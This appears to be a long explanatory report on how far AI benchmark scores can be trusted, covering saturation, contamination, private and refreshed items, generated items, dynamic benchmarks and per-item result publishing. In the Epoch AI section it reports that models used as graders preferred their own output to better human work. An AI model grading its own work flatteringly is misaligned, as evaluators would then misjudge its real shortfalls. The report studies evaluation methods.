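An adapted setup can also supply some of the ability, for example by keeping a map of each environment or suggesting what to try next. Harding and Sharadin say that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it makes sense to treat the combination as a new model. The safest reading of the 100% is that Astra and this setup together can solve ARC-AGI-3. Someone who plans to use Astra with different software can't assume the same result.

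Comparisons between models need even more care. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That put it almost nine points ahead of Astra under equal conditions. Astra's 100% isn't comparable with Fable's 79%, because it shows Astra at its best rather than under general conditions. But Fable's lead on the standard setup doesn't prove that it has the greater ability either, since that setup may not suit both models equally well.

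Either score is a large advance on the results from the test's release, when *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, models could clearly do something they couldn't do before. The scores don't show whether that is a general skill at working out unfamiliar rules or a skill at environments like these. Researchers would need a control benchmark to find out.

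### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

This is evidence about criterion validity. Somebody who relied on the index to choose a model for Epoch AI's work would have wrongly expected the two models to be equally good. Model rankings are often similar across benchmarks, but models that tie on an index can still differ greatly. An index combines many scores into one number, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in writing can tie with one that has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

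The tasks came from one organisation that specialises in AI research, and the grades reflect what its staff consider good work, so the result doesn't show that Fable is 17 points more capable in general. A law firm or a hospital might find a smaller gap, or find the other model ahead. The index can still be useful despite this result, because an index can separate strong models from weak ones even if it fails to separate two that are close together.

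None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though Fable's average was about 82%. Both can be true because a report can be good in most respects and still leave out the point that would make it useful. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. A benchmark with short, definite answers gives a model few chances to make these mistakes.

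Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, which supports the claim that they can do that task but not that they can do research in general. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so if Epoch AI had used them as graders instead of grading by hand, it might not have noticed how far they fell short.

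## Which safeguards keep a benchmark informative?

Epoch AI's index could not separate Astra from Fable, and single benchmarks also become less able to separate models as the models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the top to be told apart. Benchmark builders try to delay saturation and limit contamination by hiding, replacing or generating items. Each of these measures addresses only some of the ways a score can mislead.

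### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' own reports or from widely cited papers. They collected the top five scores on each and calculated a saturation index:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models have identical scores, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows larger than chance would explain. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9.

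The standard error depends on the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number. They treat a benchmark of 1,000 items as if it had about 32. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and with the full numbers the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 1,000 items:

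| | Reduced sample size | Full sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Items counted | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Standard error: √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / items) | 7.9 points | 1.4 points |
| R | 0.25 | 1.43 |
| Saturation index | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The same scores show very high saturation in one column and low saturation in the other. Even the low figure doesn't mean the top-scoring model is better than the fifth, since chance can easily produce a gap of 1.43 standard errors.

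The choice has a similar effect on the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples. The last column recalculates their index with the full number of items:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Published index | Index with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly replaced questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
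| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Counting every item can only lower the index, so it could only reduce the total of 29. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this, the order of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them remained in the same category, so the order is more trustworthy than the total.

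They also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index. Using more items is still a good way to separate models with similar scores.

### Saturation without contamination

Saturation alone is not evidence of contamination. Models that have learned school arithmetic will score near 100% on a test of it, even if they have never seen the test items. That seems to have happened with GSM8K, since leading models do just as well on new versions of its problems. Akhtar and colleagues likewise say that saturation is welcome if the benchmark is valid and the models have mastered the task.

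Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five models each score 90% on 1,000 items, which gives a saturation index of 1. If one then memorises enough answers to score 98%, the index drops to about 0.16, although the benchmark has become less informative.

Models' scores can also cluster well below the maximum, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. LiveBench had the highest value on their index among the five examples, although its leading models scored only about 79%. The index doesn't account for the distance from a perfect score, so someone has to examine the scores and the remaining errors to distinguish stagnation from saturation.

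### Do private or expert-written benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues found similar saturation in public and private benchmarks and rejected the idea that public ones saturate faster. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks saturate whether or not they are private, there is a 6% chance that none of the four would be saturated. Even that result would have been weak evidence, in a simple count, that privacy slows saturation, so finding no difference is very little evidence that it doesn't.

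Expert-curated benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average and so had more time to saturate. The share of saturated benchmarks rose only modestly with age, from 42.9% among those released in the past two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-curated benchmarks were also less saturated at comparable ages, which suggests that expertise helps, but they acknowledge that age may still explain part of the difference.

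They name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-curated benchmarks that have stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. This already looks out of date for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. One high score isn't enough to calculate the index, which uses the top five scores, but better models can now score only slightly higher.

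BIG-Bench Hard is more difficult to judge. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) had included a harder version of a BIG-Bench Hard task two years earlier. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that many leaderboards leave out newer models, so a low saturation index may describe models that are no longer the best. Humanity's Last Exam had low saturation too, but the best scores have since risen much closer to the limit that its disputed answers may set.

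### Private items

Keeping items private addresses the most direct form of contamination, since developers can't accidentally collect a question that has never been online. But a model can still improve on the private items by learning the style of the public ones, and the private items can still contain shortcuts. Errors in the answer key also become harder to find, because outsiders can't check it. FutureHouse could audit the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because they were public.

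Keeping the questions secret may also become less effective over time. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's computers and trust the company not to keep them for training.

A weaker measure is to publish the items with a unique random string that marks them as test data. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, includes this or encryption among its 46 criteria for a good benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any text that contains it. This works only if developers run the search and if whoever copied the item also copied the string. A student who paraphrases a question on a forum, for example, won't include the string.

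A company can also test its models on a benchmark that only it can see. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, compared with 68.5% for the previous model (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI published nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks and gave no scores for other companies' models. Such a test may be free of contamination, but outsiders cannot verify this.

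### Replacing items regularly

LiveBench replaces its questions as they age. White and colleagues draw its questions from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, film plots, research abstracts and public datasets. In one task, a program adds spelling mistakes to a new research abstract, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. Every question has a definite answer, so scoring doesn't require a judge model.

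White and colleagues update their benchmark, LiveBench, every month. Each update replaces a sixth of the questions on average, so the whole set changes about every six months. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and keep new questions private for a month, so about a sixth of the questions behind the public leaderboard are private at any time.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised every public answer. It gets all of the public five-sixths right and 60% of the private sixth, for a total of about 93%. The overall score is badly inflated, but the gap between its scores on public and private questions reveals the problem. After six months all the memorised questions are gone, and the same model scores about 60%.

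LiveCodeBench does much the same with programming problems, where a problem's age seems to affect scores. White and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did much worse on Codeforces problems published after their training date. On older problems, the models did better the more often the problem appeared on GitHub.

Replacing items doesn't prevent a model from practising the task. LiveBench uses new abstracts for its spelling-correction task, for example, but a model can still practise correcting spelling. New items can also have wrong answers, and builders have less time to find them. LiveBench replaces its easiest tasks first, so a score of 70% one year may represent more ability than 70% the year before. A fair comparison requires testing both models on the same set.

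Keeping a benchmark fresh also takes continual work. White and colleagues limit the LiveBench leaderboard to about 50 models and 200 new questions a month, which still leaves up to 10,000 responses to collect and grade. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) describes LiveBench as still replacing a sixth of its questions each month.

### Items generated by a program

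A program can produce new items at almost no cost and calculate the answers as it goes. LiveBench uses one to make zebra puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who has which attributes. In one of them, three people stand in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby:

- The person who likes garlic is on the far left.
- The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the person who likes magic tricks.
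- The Chinese person is between the person who likes cucumber and the person who likes puzzles.

The Chinese person must be in the middle. The garlic lover is on the left, so the cucumber lover can't be there. The person who likes puzzles is therefore on the left, and the cucumber lover is on the right. The Thai person has somebody to their left, so they must be on the right, and the person in the middle does magic tricks. That leaves filmmaking as the Thai person's hobby.

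Generating test items with a program guards against memorised answers and, if the program is correct, against wrong answer keys. But the evaluator has to keep generating new items. ZebraLogic is a fixed set of generated zebra puzzles, and many of them leaked into Olmo 3's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues also found many easier zebra puzzles in that data, so a model can get plenty of practice at this type of puzzle even if its test puzzles are new.

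Items built from templates can also contain shortcuts. In *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined BabiQA, a test of simple deduction. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. They grouped about 1,000 items according to which models got them right, and the groups largely matched the items' correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name.

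The main limitation of generating tasks with a program is that somebody must be able to describe the tasks exactly. This works for logic puzzles and arithmetic, but not for legal advice.

### Items written by language models

Language models can write benchmark questions on a much wider range of subjects than a simple program can, and far more cheaply than experts. But their answer keys are less reliable, because a model may write a question it can't answer correctly itself.

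Generating benchmark items with a language model may not prevent contamination, because the model can reproduce or lightly reword a question it saw in training. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend checking such items for contamination. The items may also contain patterns that other models can exploit, as Chandak and colleagues found with machine-written answer options.

Reuel and colleagues point to a useful rule from bioinformatics: the methods being tested shouldn't help create the answers they are tested against. A benchmark written by one company's model may favour that company's other models, for example because they share its mistakes. Akhtar and colleagues found low saturation in fully synthetic benchmarks, but those benchmarks were recent, so it is too early to say that they last longer.

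### When writing against the latest model stops helping

Dynabench, where people write items to fool current models, is meant to keep a benchmark difficult as models improve. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, proved that progress under this method can stall after three rounds. They studied an idealised version in which each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a model that gets a small share of the current data wrong. Call this share ε.
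2. People find all the cases on which the model fails.
3. The organisers mix these cases with the original data and the failures from earlier rounds, and the next round begins.

At the end, the models from all rounds vote on each answer. If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough to remove every error. Each new model would be right wherever an earlier one was wrong, so at least two of the three would always be right.

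Real training leaves some errors. If the original data resemble the cases that matter, three rounds reduce the vote's error to roughly ε², up to a constant factor, or about 1% when ε is 10%. But Shirali and colleagues constructed cases in which more rounds never bring the error below ε²/8, or 0.125% for the same ε.

New models can lose abilities that earlier models had. Suppose the data have grown to 20 equal parts, each from a different round, and developers accept an error rate of 5%. A model can meet that target while getting every item in one part wrong, including cases that an earlier model had learned.

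The proof shows only that progress can stall. To see whether this happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the method 100 times on CIFAR-10's pictures and 50 times on SNLI's sentence pairs. They kept only items that an existing model had answered correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The error still levelled off above zero. The models were small, and the simulation gave more weight to existing items instead of having people write new ones.

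Wrong labels make this worse. If the share of items with random labels is high relative to the model's error rate, the failures that people collect soon consist largely of those items. For much the same reason, the filter in Humanity's Last Exam was more likely to keep questions with wrong answer keys.

Shirali and colleagues also designed a method that repeats the three-round process three times and combines the results. It reduces the error to roughly ε³, or about 0.1% in the example, but needs nine rounds of data collection. They warn that this may be too complicated to organise.

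The result concerns models that developers train on the collected items. Such items may still be useful for testing, since a new set can reveal weaknesses that an old one missed. But the result is a reason to doubt that adding harder items to a benchmark will, by itself, keep producing better models.

### Checking reused and contaminated items

Bean and colleagues advise builders who reuse a benchmark to say so, describe its known strengths and weaknesses, explain what they changed, and report scores on both versions. These details would let readers see whether the new version has kept mistakes from the original, as GSM-MC did from GSM8K. Bean and colleagues prefer new items to reused ones, but new items are hard to produce in fields where only a few experts can write them.

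The recommended safeguards against contamination are testing for it, withholding some items from publication, and searching common training data for the source material. For GSM8K, the recommendation is to add both an identifying string and withheld items. The search is the weakest safeguard because the usual filters missed nearly all the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data.

Bean and colleagues also point out that a widely used benchmark can become misleading even if none of its items leak, because researchers keep whichever methods raise its score. Builders can't detect this with held-back items of the same kind, so they also need tests of a different kind.

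Benchmarks also need ongoing maintenance. Reuel and colleagues want builders to name a contact person, keep a channel open for error reports, and check at least once a year that the code still works. Akhtar and colleagues add that builders should decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark, instead of waiting until its scores are useless.

### Publishing results for each item

A single percentage doesn't show which items a model got wrong. Jiang and colleagues want evaluators to publish each item with every model's response and score. Their OpenEval collection already covers more than 225,000 items from 64 benchmarks, with over eight million responses.

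Results from 66 models on 567 MMLU questions show how per-question data can help identify flawed questions. The analysis correlated whether a model got each question right with its total on all the others. For one question the correlation was 0.84, so strong models usually got it right and weak ones usually didn't. For another it was −0.45, which means models that did better on the other questions tended to do worse on this one. Likely explanations include a wrong answer key and ambiguous wording, so an expert should review the question.

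Like a search by model agreement, this method can't flag a wrong answer key that every model matches. If the strongest models have memorised a wrong answer, the question will also look like a good one.

Publishing items also exposes them to future models, so some researchers have proposed encrypting benchmarks or restricting access. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between the companies that hold the data and everyone else, and that open results help more people detect contamination. Both concerns are reasonable. As a compromise, a builder can follow LiveBench in delaying publication, keeping items private while they count towards a current score and releasing them with all the responses when new items replace them.

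### Control benchmarks and real use

A control benchmark can reveal shallow generalization, which private and refreshed items don't detect. But the control has to be able to show a gain, and two of the controls Spiesberger and colleagues used were poorly suited to that. A control can also be too easy, contaminated or too small. At a score of 50%, a test with 100 items has a margin of error of about ten points, so it could easily miss a five-point improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues also ran five more tests to check that the extra training hadn't damaged other abilities, which is a useful precaution but doesn't replace a good control.

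Real use provides a more demanding check. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that, after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The changes came from AI agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which couldn't respond to feedback as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability. The result does show that a 60% pass rate doesn't mean maintainers would accept 60% of the agents' changes.

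### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would record who reviewed the items and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a separate score for that part. Companies would have to give the same information about their internal benchmarks.

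The proposal responds to the way businesses use scores. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads that a model scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and reorganises a team around it, unaware that some tasks had leaked and others had unfair tests. The same could have happened with SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reported how many of its tasks were broken. OpenAI published the findings of its audits but, as Ganhotra notes, not a verdict on each task, so outsiders can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate a model's score.

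An audit trail wouldn't correct any of these faults, and a company could fill one in with vague assurances. Companies already disclose in footnotes that a model may have memorised some tasks, but still advertise the full score. The second score is therefore the most useful part of the proposal, because it lets a buyer see how much of the result depends on doubtful items. Publishing the verdict on each item would also let outsiders check that score.

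### Reuse, expert curation and crowdsourcing compared

These safeguards can improve a benchmark from any source, but each source starts with different strengths and weaknesses. The figures below are examples from particular benchmarks, not averages:

| | Reuse | Expert curation | Crowdsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low to collect, but checking can be expensive: 404 hours of engineers' time for SWE-Bench Pro | High: about $240 per question for GPQA | Low: about $0.50 per item for SNLI and $1.00 for Adversarial NLI |
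| Scale | Large: 15,908 questions in MMLU | Small: 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, 2,500 in Humanity's Last Exam | Very large: 570,152 sentence pairs in SNLI |
| Answer quality | Inherits old errors: about 6.5% of MMLU questions, and about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks | Depends on independent checks: experts dispute about 15% of answers in Humanity's Last Exam | Good for simple questions if several people check, but a majority can share a mistake or hide a real disagreement |
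| Exposure | Highest, since the material is often online before the benchmark exists | Low at first, and builders can keep items private, but published questions leak, as GPQA's did | Low at first, but builders usually publish the items, and workers may copy from chatbots |
| Shortcuts | Exam conventions and answer options can give clues: 39% on MMLU without the questions, against 25% for guessing | A few writers' habits may show, and filtering out what certain models can solve distorts comparisons | Often strong: 67% on SNLI without the caption, against 34% for always choosing the most common label |
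| Fit to the claimed ability | Good if the material closely matches the real task, but passing its tests may not be enough: maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes that METR studied | Good for specialist knowledge, weaker for open-ended work if every question needs one short answer | Good for everyday language and differences of opinion, poor for specialist knowledge |
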